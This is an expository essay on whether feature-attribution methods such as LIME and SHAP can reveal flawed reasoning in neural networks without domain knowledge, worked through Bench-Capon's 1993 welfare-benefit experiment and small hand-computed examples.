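# Whether feature-attribution explanations reveal flawed reasoning in neural networks without domain knowledge

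## What the question asks

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each input feature a number for its contribution to that output. SHAP and LIME are two of the most widely used methods. People who build or audit models often use them to check whether a model that answers correctly does so for good reasons. The question is whether this check works for someone who does not already know what the good reasons are.

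### What accuracy leaves open

A trained classifier is a function that takes a case, described by a list of features such as an applicant's age and savings, and returns a label such as "eligible" or "not eligible". When the classifier is a neural network, a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the labels it returns match the known labels on a large set of examples. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) write *g* for the trained function and *f* for the correct one, which gives every case its true label. The classifier is wrong about a case *x* when *g(x)* and *f(x)* differ. Test accuracy measures how often *g* and *f* agree on examples that weren't used in training.

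High accuracy means that *g* agrees with *f* on cases like those in the test set, which can be true of many different functions. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) describes a fictional welfare benefit for which an applicant must meet six conditions. In one version of the data, refused applicants failed about four conditions on average. A model that checked only four of the six would therefore refuse nearly all of them and classify 98.95 percent of cases correctly.

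Real benchmarks have the same weakness. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models on medical questions with the accompanying images removed. Scores dropped steeply on the NEJM benchmark but stayed stable on the JAMA benchmark. This means that models could answer many of the JAMA questions from the text alone, so a good score on that benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read a scan.

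In *The Case for Model Science*, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) describe a worse case from the COVID-19 pandemic. The models that scored best on benchmarks for detecting the disease in chest X-rays were often picking up features of particular hospitals, such as medical devices visible in the image. Biecek and colleagues think that saliency maps, attributions drawn as a heat map over an image, might have exposed the fault. Whether they would have done so depends largely on who was looking at them.

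### One decision, one score per feature

*Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij) gives an example attribution for a single benefit decision. The applicant is an 84-year-old woman with modest savings who lives 74 miles from the hospital where her husband is an out-patient. She has paid four of her last five contributions. She meets all six conditions for the benefit, and the network correctly finds her eligible.

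The explanation is a chart with a bar showing each feature's score. A bar to the right means the feature pushed the output towards "eligible", a bar to the left means it pushed towards refusal, and a longer bar means a stronger push. The scores add up to roughly the network's output for her case. Most of the features in the benefit rule have high scores in her favour. Only the contribution she did not pay counts noticeably against her, as it should.

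Her gender, the type of patient, and the distance to the hospital also belong to the rule but have low scores. The low score for gender is harmless, because the rule sets different pension ages for men and women and at 84 she is past both. The low scores for patient type and distance probably reflect a real fault, because separate tests showed that the network handled the condition combining those two features badly. All three low scores look alike on the chart, so only someone who knows the rule can tell which are suspicious, and other readers have no reason to worry about any of them.

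### Unsound rationales and three kinds of flaw

Steging and colleagues define a rationale as the body of knowledge that can justify a decision, such as the rule behind it. The word has to mean something slightly different when applied to a model, namely the rule or set of conditions by which the model actually reaches its outputs, whether or not that rule would justify them. A rationale is unsound if it differs from the correct rule, even if most of the outputs are right.

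A missing condition is a flaw in which the model ignores something that the correct rule requires. Trevor Bench-Capon, who invented the fictional benefit for a 1993 experiment, found this flaw in networks from his first round of training. His rule requires the applicant to live near the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient and far from it if the spouse is an out-patient. When he tested the networks on cases in which only this condition decided the answer, they classified every applicant as eligible.

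In a distorted condition, the model uses the right features but applies them incorrectly. After Bench-Capon changed the training data, his networks did respond to age and gender, but they began to treat women as old enough at 45 and men at 50, instead of the correct ages of 60 and 65.

The remaining kind of flaw is reliance on a spurious signal, an input pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the correct rule. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that the network relies on a tag the hospital prints on the image.

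Many papers call such a signal a shortcut, though usage varies. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" for a model's decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines the term more formally. A correlation between the label and a feature is spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

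Some of these correlations exist in the world. Pictures of waterbirds tend to have water in the background, so a model can classify most birds correctly by their surroundings. Others come from data collection, as when a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal that a model relies on either kind, because new test images will usually contain the water too, and test images from the same collection will contain the signature.

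(The kinds can occur together. A network that reads the hospital tag may also have stopped looking at the knee.)

### Three steps from flaw to discovery

For an attribution to reveal a flaw to a person who lacks the correct rule, three things have to go right:

1. The attribution faithfully reflects the model.
2. The flaw leaves a visible mark in the attribution.
3. The person reads that mark as a flaw.

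Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. They argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by eye, since a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. To show how much the two can differ, they imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because odd-looking highlights go with wrong answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer.

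So a test of faithfulness has to involve the model itself. One crude test is to replace the model's weights with random numbers. A method that still gives the same explanation explains nothing about the model, a result from 2018 that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still takes as a minimum standard. Passing this test does not make a method faithful in every case. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be, because an explanation simplifies the model and must lose something. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs.

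Even a faithful explanation can fail to show a flaw. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added a patch to training images so that it went with the label "sheep". The model learned to look for the patch, and afterwards it often misclassified sheep without one as cows. The researchers then ran Grad-CAM, a standard method for drawing saliency maps, on one of these misclassified sheep. The map could not point to the patch because the image didn't contain one. A perfectly faithful account of how the model treated that image would have had the same limitation.

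A reader can miss a distorted condition even when the explanation shows the feature concerned. A network with Bench-Capon's wrong pension ages would count age in favour of the 84-year-old woman from the benefit example, but so would a correct network, because she is above both the faulty threshold of 45 and the correct one of 60. A high score for age therefore doesn't show which threshold the network uses. A woman of 50 makes a better test, because the faulty network would count her age in her favour, while the correct rule would refuse her. But the chart for her case would look wrong only to a reader who knew that the correct threshold is 60.

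Chen and colleagues argue on principle that a person needs outside knowledge to learn from an explanation that a model is mistaken. Existing methods compute the explanation from *g* alone, so it has no information about *f* beyond what *g* already had. Without outside knowledge, a person can learn from it only how the model behaves. They illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and watches a model sort texts by topic. When an attribution highlights the word "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects this string of characters with the category "sports". This helps the alien predict the model but gives it no hint of whether the connection is a good one. Software developers who debug models with attributions, by contrast, already know the right answers and can compare.

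Even learning how the model behaves can be difficult. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people unlabelled curves with a highlighted region, in the style of a feature attribution. A simulated AI sorted the curves by whether that region held a peak or a valley. The highlighting was entirely correct for 51 participants. After training with feedback, these participants predicted the AI's answers with a mean accuracy of 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and only 14 of them could say what pattern the AI was using. The experiment did not test whether people could find a flaw, because the simulated AI always followed the correct rule. Baer and colleagues leave the case of an explanation that is "right about the model and wrong about the task" for later work.

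### How much the reader already knows

Domain knowledge is what a person knows, before seeing the explanation, about the correct rule or about which features may properly matter. The amount varies widely. A benefits officer who can consult the six conditions knows the whole rule. The engineer with the arthritis network may know little about knees, but she knows that a hospital's tag should not decide a diagnosis. An experiment that hides the rule from its participants does not necessarily remove this kind of common knowledge. So if people spot a model's reliance on a tag, that does not show they needed no domain knowledge.

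To remove common knowledge as well, researchers have to remove the meaning from the task. Baer and colleagues did this with their unlabelled curves. Chen and colleagues asked people to predict incomes from education and age, and renamed the two features "A" and "B" for one group.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish two things a reader might know. The first is relevance, meaning which features ought to count at all. Most people would object to a model that used race to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The second is mechanism, meaning how a feature ought to count, for instance that more education should lower the prediction. Common knowledge is much richer about relevance, so lay readers will probably do best with spurious signals, provided that the signal shows up in the attribution and has a recognisable form. They might catch a distorted condition if the model had the direction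 of an effect backwards, but would be unlikely to if it had a threshold off by fifteen years. To catch a missing condition, they would have to know that a feature should have scored higher than it did.

Common knowledge can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues mention a model that separates genuine hotel reviews from invented ones partly by the word "Chicago". The word looks like an accident of the data, and is partly that, because the hotels were in Chicago. But it may also be a real clue, because people who invent reviews tend to name the city and leave out specifics such as the street or neighbourhood. Whether a feature is relevant also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that the water behind a waterbird is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics, but relevant if the task is to classify them by habitat.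 Adebayo and colleagues write that "domain expertise is ultimately required" to rule that a signal is spurious. That seems too strict for a hospital tag, but it is more reasonable for the type of scanner, which another team's hip-fracture model relied on.

Someone who knows the full rule doesn't need attributions, because they can write test cases from the rule and count the model's mistakes. Someone with no relevant knowledge is in the position of the alien. If attributions help find unsound rationales, they mostly help the people in between, who have some idea of what should matter but couldn't write down the rule.

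## The 1993 welfare-benefit experiment

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented the hospital-visit benefit to find out how neural networks could be used in law. A legal concept is open-textured if the law does not settle in advance exactly which cases fall under it, as with "elderly". Earlier programs could handle such concepts only after an expert had analysed them by hand, whereas a neural network seemed to need only decided cases. Its builder might not need to understand the domain, or even know which facts mattered, because training could pick out the relevant ones.

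Critics objected that a network gives answers without the reasons a legal decision needs. Some researchers replied that one could recover the reasons from the trained network's weights. Bench-Capon turned the dispute into three questions: whether a network can classify cases well when it learns only from past cases, whether examining the trained network reveals an acceptable rationale, and whether a person can derive the rules of the domain from the network.

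### The rule and the data

The benefit is artificial so that the answers can be checked against a known rule. In a real domain that nobody understood well, Bench-Capon would have had nothing to compare the network's rationale with. Pensioners claim the benefit to cover the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital, and they must meet all six conditions:

1. The applicant has reached pension age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
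2. The applicant has paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant's capital is no more than £3,000.
6. The applicant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient.

In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues rank these conditions by how hard they should be for a network to learn. The spouse and absence conditions are the easiest, since each depends on one yes-or-no fact. The capital condition requires a threshold, and the contributions condition requires a count. The age-gender and patient-distance conditions are the hardest because the effect of one feature depends on another. Gender matters only for applicants between 60 and 65. A long distance counts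 against the spouse of an in-patient and in favour of the spouse of an out-patient.

(Bench-Capon conceded that a rule this sharp is not really open-textured and only looks so to someone who doesn't know it. He also ran versions with blurred boundaries and got broadly the same results.)

The six conditions use twelve features. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant features to see whether they would confuse the networks, so each case had 64 inputs. A program generated 2,400 training cases, half of them eligible. For each of the six conditions, it made 200 of the 1,200 ineligible applicants fail that condition and filled in their other features at random. As a result, most refused applicants in this data, called type A, failed several conditions. In type B data, which Bench-Capon introduced later in the experiment, every refused applicant fails exactly one condition.

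He trained three networks, each with 64 inputs and one output. One had a single hidden layer of 12 nodes, another had hidden layers of 24 and 6 nodes, and the largest had hidden layers of 24, 10 and 3 nodes. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Hidden layers | Trained on A, tested on A | Trained on A, tested on B | Trained on B, tested on A | Trained on B, tested on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
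| One | 99.25 | 72.25 | 99.25 | 97.91 |
| Two | 98.90 | 76.67 | 99.00 | 98.08 |
| Three | 98.75 | 74.33 | training failed | training failed |

### Two conditions missing

Judging by the first column alone, the answer to the first question was yes. Bench-Capon thought this level of performance might be acceptable even in a legal application. He then examined how the networks trained on type A data used age. He built test cases that met every condition except possibly the age-gender one, varied the age from 0 to 100 in steps of five for men and for women, and plotted the output.

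A correct network would output 0 below pension age and 1 from that age on. The networks with one and two hidden layers gave outputs close to 1 at almost every age, even for small children, and gender made no difference. The largest network responded to both age and gender, but its age thresholds were far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. None of the three networks used the patient-distance condition, and its plot was a flat line near 1.

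Bench-Capon then retrained the networks on type B data. The largest never got much above 80 percent. The other two now responded to all the features in the rule but distorted some of its conditions. The pension ages were 15 years too low, and the network accepted spouses of out-patients at 40 miles, although such spouses should live at least 50 miles away. The distance plot for in-patients was almost exact.

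Yet the first and third columns of the table hardly differ. The network with one hidden layer scored 99.25 percent on type A tests both when it ignored two of the six conditions and when it roughly followed all six. This comparison is better evidence than another that Bench-Capon draws, that the only network to use age at first was also the least accurate. The gap there was ten cases in 2,000, which could easily be due to chance.

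### Why the accuracy stayed high

Suppose a model applies four conditions correctly and assumes that everyone meets the age-gender and patient-distance conditions. It will approve every eligible applicant. It can go wrong only on the 400 refusals that the program designed to fail one of the two ignored conditions, and only if the applicant happens to meet the other four. Bench-Capon put the chance of meeting each of those at one half. That gives

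400 × (1/2)⁴ = 25 errors in 2,400 cases,

or an accuracy of 98.95 percent. On his 2,000 test cases the same model would make about 21 errors. The three networks made 15, 22 and 25.

Even a much cruder model catches most of the 1,200 refusals. One that checks only whether the applicant is the patient's spouse catches 700, made up of the 200 designed to fail that condition and half of the other 1,000. A model that checks two conditions catches 1,000, and one that checks three catches 1,125.

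The figure of one half depends on how the program filled in the remaining values, which the 1993 description ("generated randomly") doesn't specify. *An Experiment in Discovering Association Rules in the Legal Domain*, by Bench-Capon, Coenen and Leng, explains that the program decided at random, separately for each remaining condition, whether the applicant met it. That amounts to a coin toss per condition, which is consistent with the 98.95 percent.

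Steging and colleagues generated their 2021 versions differently, by drawing each feature at random from its full range. The conditions then have unequal chances of being met. Of the 32 possible patterns of five contributions, only six contain at least four payments, a chance of 0.1875. Being a spouse and not being absent have a chance of 0.5 each. Capital runs from 0 to £10,000, so the chance of staying under the limit is about 0.3. An applicant meets all four conditions with probability

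0.1875 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.014.

So among a third of the refusals, the model that ignores two conditions wrongly approves about 1.4 percent. It therefore makes six errors in 2,400 cases, an accuracy of about 99.8 percent.

In type B data, a third of the ineligible applicants fail only the age-gender condition or only the patient-distance condition, and the model approves all of them. These applicants make up a sixth of all cases, so the model's accuracy falls to about 83 percent. Steging and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 type A cases and measured 99.8 percent accuracy on type A tests and 81 to 83 percent on type B tests.

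Bench-Capon's own networks scored below 83 percent on type B data, and the two missing conditions cannot explain all of their errors. If the networks got nearly every eligible applicant right, as their type A scores suggest, they must have approved about half of the type B applicants who should have been refused, rather than the third that the missing conditions would explain. They probably added up the evidence from the remaining conditions and refused an applicant only when enough of it favored refusal. That would be a fault in how they used conditions they had supposedly learned.

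Type A accuracy also barely reflects such a fault. With a coin toss per condition, only one ineligible applicant in 32 fails just a single condition. A model could approve all of these applicants, refuse everyone who failed two or more conditions, and still score 98.4 percent.

By the same calculation, the type A training data gave the networks few cases from which to learn the age-gender and patient-distance conditions. Of the 2,400 cases, the age-gender condition alone decided the outcome in probably about six, and the patient-distance condition alone in another six. The type B training data had 200 of each.

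### Reading the network without the rule

Bench-Capon's plots revealed the missing conditions, but he needed domain knowledge to make the plots. He had to know to plot age and gender together and to set the inputs for the other five conditions to values that satisfied them.

Someone who doesn't know the rule might vary the 64 features one at a time, starting from an approved applicant. For the network with one hidden layer, they should find about 56 features that barely affect the output. Of these, 52 are irrelevant under the rule, but age, gender, distance and patient type should matter. The plots for all 56 are similarly flat, so they don't show which four the network gets wrong. Common knowledge would help with age, since a benefit for pensioners should not go to a child. It would help less with distance, because a reader might expect distance to matter for travel costs but would be unlikely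 to guess that living near the hospital should count in favour of one applicant and against another.

Even in the retrained network, Bench-Capon found nothing in the raw weights to suggest that gender mattered more than some of the noise features. He could trace gender's effect only because he knew that it should change the effect of age.

For his third question, whether one can derive rules from a network, he tried something closer to a modern feature ranking. He inverted the network, making the outcome the input and the 64 features the outputs, and trained it on the cases. He then entered "eligible" and read off a value between 0 and 1 for each feature. A value near 0.5 meant that the feature seemed not to matter. The further a value was from 0.5, the more important the feature appeared.

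Most of the ranking made sense. Being a spouse came first (0.995), followed by absence (0.016). The five contributions had values between 0.797 and 0.920, capital had 0.118, and age had 0.779. Gender was only twelfth (0.354), behind two noise features (0.776 and 0.720). Distance (0.56) and patient type (0.409) were not among the top twelve.

This happens because such a network receives only the outcome as input, so the best it can do for each feature is return roughly the average value among eligible applicants. All of them are spouses, which gives a value near 1. Their capital lies between 0 and £3,000, which averages 0.15 on a scale that ends at £10,000. But some eligible applicants live near the hospital and have a spouse who is an in-patient there, while others live far away and have a spouse who is an out-patient. Averaging the two groups gives a middling distance and about half in-patients,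 as one would expect if neither feature mattered.

In this pattern, which logicians call an exclusive or, the outcome depends on whether the two features match, and neither feature alone carries any information about it. Any method that relates each feature to the outcome separately will miss such a pair, however much data it has. Bench-Capon noted that these two features "could not be expected to be detected" by his method.

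The method has a further problem, which he does not discuss. The inverted network is a second trained model, and its values describe the cases it learned from rather than the classifier. The method is therefore not faithful, in the sense now used for attributions. Eligible applicants look alike in type A and type B data, so inversion should give much the same values for both. Age would rank as important even if the classifier ignored it.

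### Does detection require prior knowledge?

Bench-Capon concluded that a rationale can be evaluated "only with respect to independent knowledge of the domain". Without such knowledge, a person who finds that a network uses four conditions cannot tell that there should be six. The person also cannot check whether the training data were suited to teaching all six, because sorting refusals by how many conditions they fail requires knowing the conditions.

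Part of this argument holds for any domain, because many different rules fit the same finite set of decisions. Later work on the same benefit shows that the difficulty remains even with better insight into the model. *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (Možina, Žabkar and colleagues, 2006) applied CN2, a program that learns readable if-then rules. These rules are the model itself, so they explain it faithfully. CN2 produced six rules that were 99 percent accurate together. It found the capital limit almost exactly and put the minimum age at 60, but it had no rule about distance and only one of the ten rules needed to cover every pair of missed contributions. It also added a false rule that refused everyone over 89.

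A lay reader might well object to the rule about people over 89, but nothing on the list would prompt them to ask about distance.

In their review of the benefit's later uses, Steging and colleagues report that HeRO, a program that learns rules with exceptions, reached high accuracy without any reference to contributions. Two other methods also made few errors, although one missed age and distance and the other missed distance and most of the contributions rule. The review also covers PADUA, a system published in 2009 in which software agents mine past decisions for arguments and debate how to classify a case. PADUA's reported accuracy was also high, and it tolerated some wrong decisions in the data, but these results don't show whether its arguments covered every condition.

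How far a model can stray from the correct rule without losing accuracy depends on the dataset. Type A data made it very easy to stray. Bench-Capon suspected that real claims would look more like type B, because people tend to apply for a benefit when they have some chance of getting it, and so fail one or two conditions by a small margin. He added that this assumes claimants have some idea of the rules. The number of conditions also matters. When Steging and colleagues reduced the benefit to the age-gender and patient-distance conditions and trained on 50,000 cases, networks learned both almost perfectly even from type A data. With only two conditions, a claim that fails one is much less likely to fail another, so a network that overlooks a condition makes more errors.

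Bench-Capon's "only" is also too strong if it means that someone must know the conditions in advance. An auditor who knows none of them could still find one by submitting invented applications to the benefits office. For example, she could take an approved applicant whose spouse is an in-patient and move the applicant's home from 20 to 80 miles away. The office would now refuse the application but the network would still approve it, so she would have found the missing condition without having suspected it. She still needs a source of correct answers for cases where the rival rules give different results. Prior knowledge of the rule can supply those answers, but an explanation computed from the network alone cannot, for the reason that Chen and colleagues give.

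Možina and colleagues tried a method that does not require the whole rule. They repeatedly split the training cases, learned rules from one part and tested them on the other, then picked the case that the rules most often got wrong. An expert explained the decision in that case, for example, that the applicant lived too far away for an in-patient's spouse, and the program had to learn rules consistent with the explanation. After seven explained cases, the program had learned both distance rules, though with a threshold of 735 instead of the 750 used in this version of the data, and a fair approximation of the contributions rule. It misclassified one of 720 test cases.

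The expert still supplied domain knowledge, but only a reason for each of seven decisions selected by the program. The selection depended on the data containing a case that the current rules got wrong. In these data, every man between 60 and 65 who failed the age condition also failed another condition. The final rules do not include gender, so they would grant the benefit to a man of 62 who met the other five conditions. No misclassified case led the program to prompt the expert about this error.

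## How LIME and SHAP compute and present explanations, 2016–2017

LIME and SHAP run the classifier on altered versions of a case, record how the output changes, and turn the changes into one score per feature. Running the classifier avoids the problem with Bench-Capon's inverted network, which reflected the cases it had learned from rather than the classifier.

In *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020), Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues invented a model small enough to follow by hand. It rates film reviews on a scale from −1 to 1. If the text contains "very good", the model returns 0.9. Otherwise it returns 0.7 if the text contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice", and 0 if it contains none of these. The model rates the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" 0.9. Only "nice", "very" and "good" can affect this rating. The table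 shows the model's output when each combination of these words is left in the text.

| None | very | good | nice | very, good | very, nice | good, nice | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Local" means that it explains one output at a time, and "model-agnostic" that it works with any model. It proceeds as follows:

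1. LIME divides the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts switched off. In an image, this means greying out the patches.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
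5. It chooses a small number of parts, *K*, and fits a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which of these parts are present. The coefficient of each part is its score.

As before, let *g* be the trained model. Let *x* be the original case, *z* an altered copy, and *z′* the list of ones and zeros that records which parts the copy retains. (Ribeiro and colleagues use the letters differently, with *f* for the model and *g* for its explanation.) Among the simple models *e* that could serve as an explanation, LIME looks for the one that minimises

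L(g, e, π) + Ω(e), where L = Σ π(z) × (g(z) − e(z′))².

L measures how badly *e* reproduces the model's outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The weight of a copy z is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any explanation with more than *K* parts. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so LIME first picks *K* parts with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

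The choice of σ can change how LIME ranks the words. Removing "very" or "good" from the full review lowers the output by 0.2, and removing "nice" changes nothing. If σ is so small that only the full review and the copies missing one word carry any weight, "very" and "good" each score 0.2 and "nice" scores 0. If σ is so large that all eight combinations count equally, the best linear fit gives "good" 0.425, "nice" 0.375 and "very" 0.125, so "nice" moves from last to second. Both sets of scores are accurate for some range of altered reviews, but a reader cannot tell from the scores alone which range LIME used.

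Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged other limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result.

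"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME's faithfulness on simple models trained to use at most ten features for any case. On average, LIME's explanations included more than 90 percent of the features these models used. This is good evidence that LIME can find which features matter to a model, but the test did not examine whether LIME shows how the model uses them, so an explanation could misstate the conditions under which a feature matters and still score well.

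LIME's copies are random, so repeated runs can also give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

### Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) came a year later. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) pointed out that LIME and five other methods all explain an output as a sum of scores, one per feature. They took their own scores from game theory. SHAP treats the features as players and uses Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing a joint gain among the players who contributed to it.

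The score of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here *M* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that does not contain *i*, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in *S*. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the values of the features in *S* are known, so the last bracket is the change in that output when the value of *i* is also known. The exclamation marks are factorials (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which the features in *S*, and no others, come before *i*.

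It is easier to work with the orderings directly. Start with an empty review and add "good", then "nice", then "very". The output rises from 0 to 0.6, then to 0.7, then to 0.9, so the words contribute 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. Three words can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | good | nice | very |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, nice, very | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| good, very, nice | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| nice, good, very | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
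| nice, very, good | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| very, good, nice | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| very, nice, good | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Average | 0.417 | 0.367 | 0.117 |

The averages are the SHAP values. They add up to 0.9, apart from rounding, because the contributions in every row do. In general, SHAP values sum to the model's output for the case minus its average output, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Here the average output is 0, which is what the model returns for an empty review. LIME does not guarantee local accuracy. With all eight combinations weighted equally, its linear model predicts 1.025 for a review that the original model rates 0.9.

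Lundberg and Lee also require consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, the feature's score must not fall. They prove that, for a given definition of an absent feature, only Shapley values satisfy both properties and give absent features a score of zero.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

A benefit network cannot run without a value for the applicant's age, so age can't simply be deleted like a word from a review. Lundberg and Lee define v(*S*) as the model's average output over cases that share this applicant's values for the features in *S*. That average is hard to compute, so they usually approximate it by keeping the applicant's values for the features in *S*, taking values for the others from a set of reference inputs called the background distribution, and averaging the model's outputs.

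The approximation treats features as independent. If a background row supplies the age but not the employment status, the model may have to score an unrealistic case, such as a retired child. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rule of Thumb* that such methods assume a model responds to synthetic cases as it does to real ones.

The scores also depend on which people are in the background data. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average xᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight and the average is taken over the background data. If a model adds 0.01 to its output for every year of age, the SHAP value of age for an 84-year-old applicant is 0.14 when the average age in the background data is 70, and 0.44 when it is 40.

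The effect can be more serious when a decision depends on a threshold. If everyone in the background data were over 65, replacing the 84-year-old woman's age with one of theirs would never change the decision of a network that applied the benefit's age threshold correctly. Her age would score zero, as it would in a network that ignored age.

### KernelSHAP

Twelve features have 4,096 possible subsets, and the 64 inputs of Bench-Capon's networks have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced for models of any type, avoids going through them all. They showed that Shapley values are also the solution to a weighted linear fit like LIME's, provided that there is no penalty for complexity and each subset has the weight

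(M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)],

where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, which forces the fit to match the model exactly at both ends. Very small and very large subsets count most. With twelve features, a subset of one has about 250 times the weight of a subset of six. LIME's weights simply fall with distance from the original.

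In the film review, all six subsets between the empty and the full one have the same weight. Each word's value then starts as the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes last. This average is (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4 for "good", 0.35 for "nice" and 0.1 for "very". The averages sum to 0.85, but the fitted values must sum to 0.9, so each word gets a third of the missing 0.05. The results are 0.417, 0.367 and 0.117, as before.

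With many features, KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits its linear model to the results, so its scores are estimates. Rawal and colleagues put the usual number of model queries per case at 500 for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, found that KernelSHAP scores for the words of a sentence varied noticeably between runs and with the background data. The study was small, and Kancharla judged the results mainly by eye. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, found a fast way to calculate SHAP values without sampling for models built from decision trees, but it does not work for neural networks.

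### Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation

Two other methods look inside the network and are common in work on images. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly, and it can be zero for an important input if the output has already levelled off. The method therefore starts from a baseline *b*, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input, adding up the gradients on the way:

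IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂g(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα.

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores sum to g(x) − g(b), but they can differ from Shapley values. For a model that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input values (1, 3), integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to the first input, whereas Shapley values split it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to this claim, and they give other sets of properties that do identify the method uniquely.

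Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from a network's output to the input pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a quantity of "relevance" and divide it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. In the basic rule, each neuron passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what each contributed during classification. If a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays about the same from layer to layer. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the proportions become enormous, so the paper gives one variant that damps them and another that treats positive and negative contributions separately. The variants can produce different heat maps for the same network and image.

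### Reading the plots

The chart for the 84-year-old woman is a single-case bar plot. A force plot places the same scores end to end, so that they lead from the average output to the output for this case. Scores that raise the output are red, and scores that lower it are blue. Both plots show the sign and size of each score.

Shapley values hide the differences between orderings by averaging over them. In the film review, "very" contributed anything from 0 to 0.3 depending on which words were already there, but the plot shows only the average, 0.117. The bars don't show that "very" counts only together with "good". The bar for "nice" is three times as long as the bar for "very", yet deleting "nice" would leave the rating at 0.9. Camburu and colleagues contrast this approach with methods that look for the smallest set of features sufficient for the output, which here is "very" and "good".

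Users combine the scores from many cases to describe a model as a whole. The simplest summary plot has one bar per feature, showing the mean absolute SHAP value. *Designing Explainable Predictive Machine Learning Artifacts* (2023) recommends this plot where people need an easily understood overview. The plot does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the model's output, so the bar for age would not reveal that a model favoured younger applicants for a pensioners' benefit.

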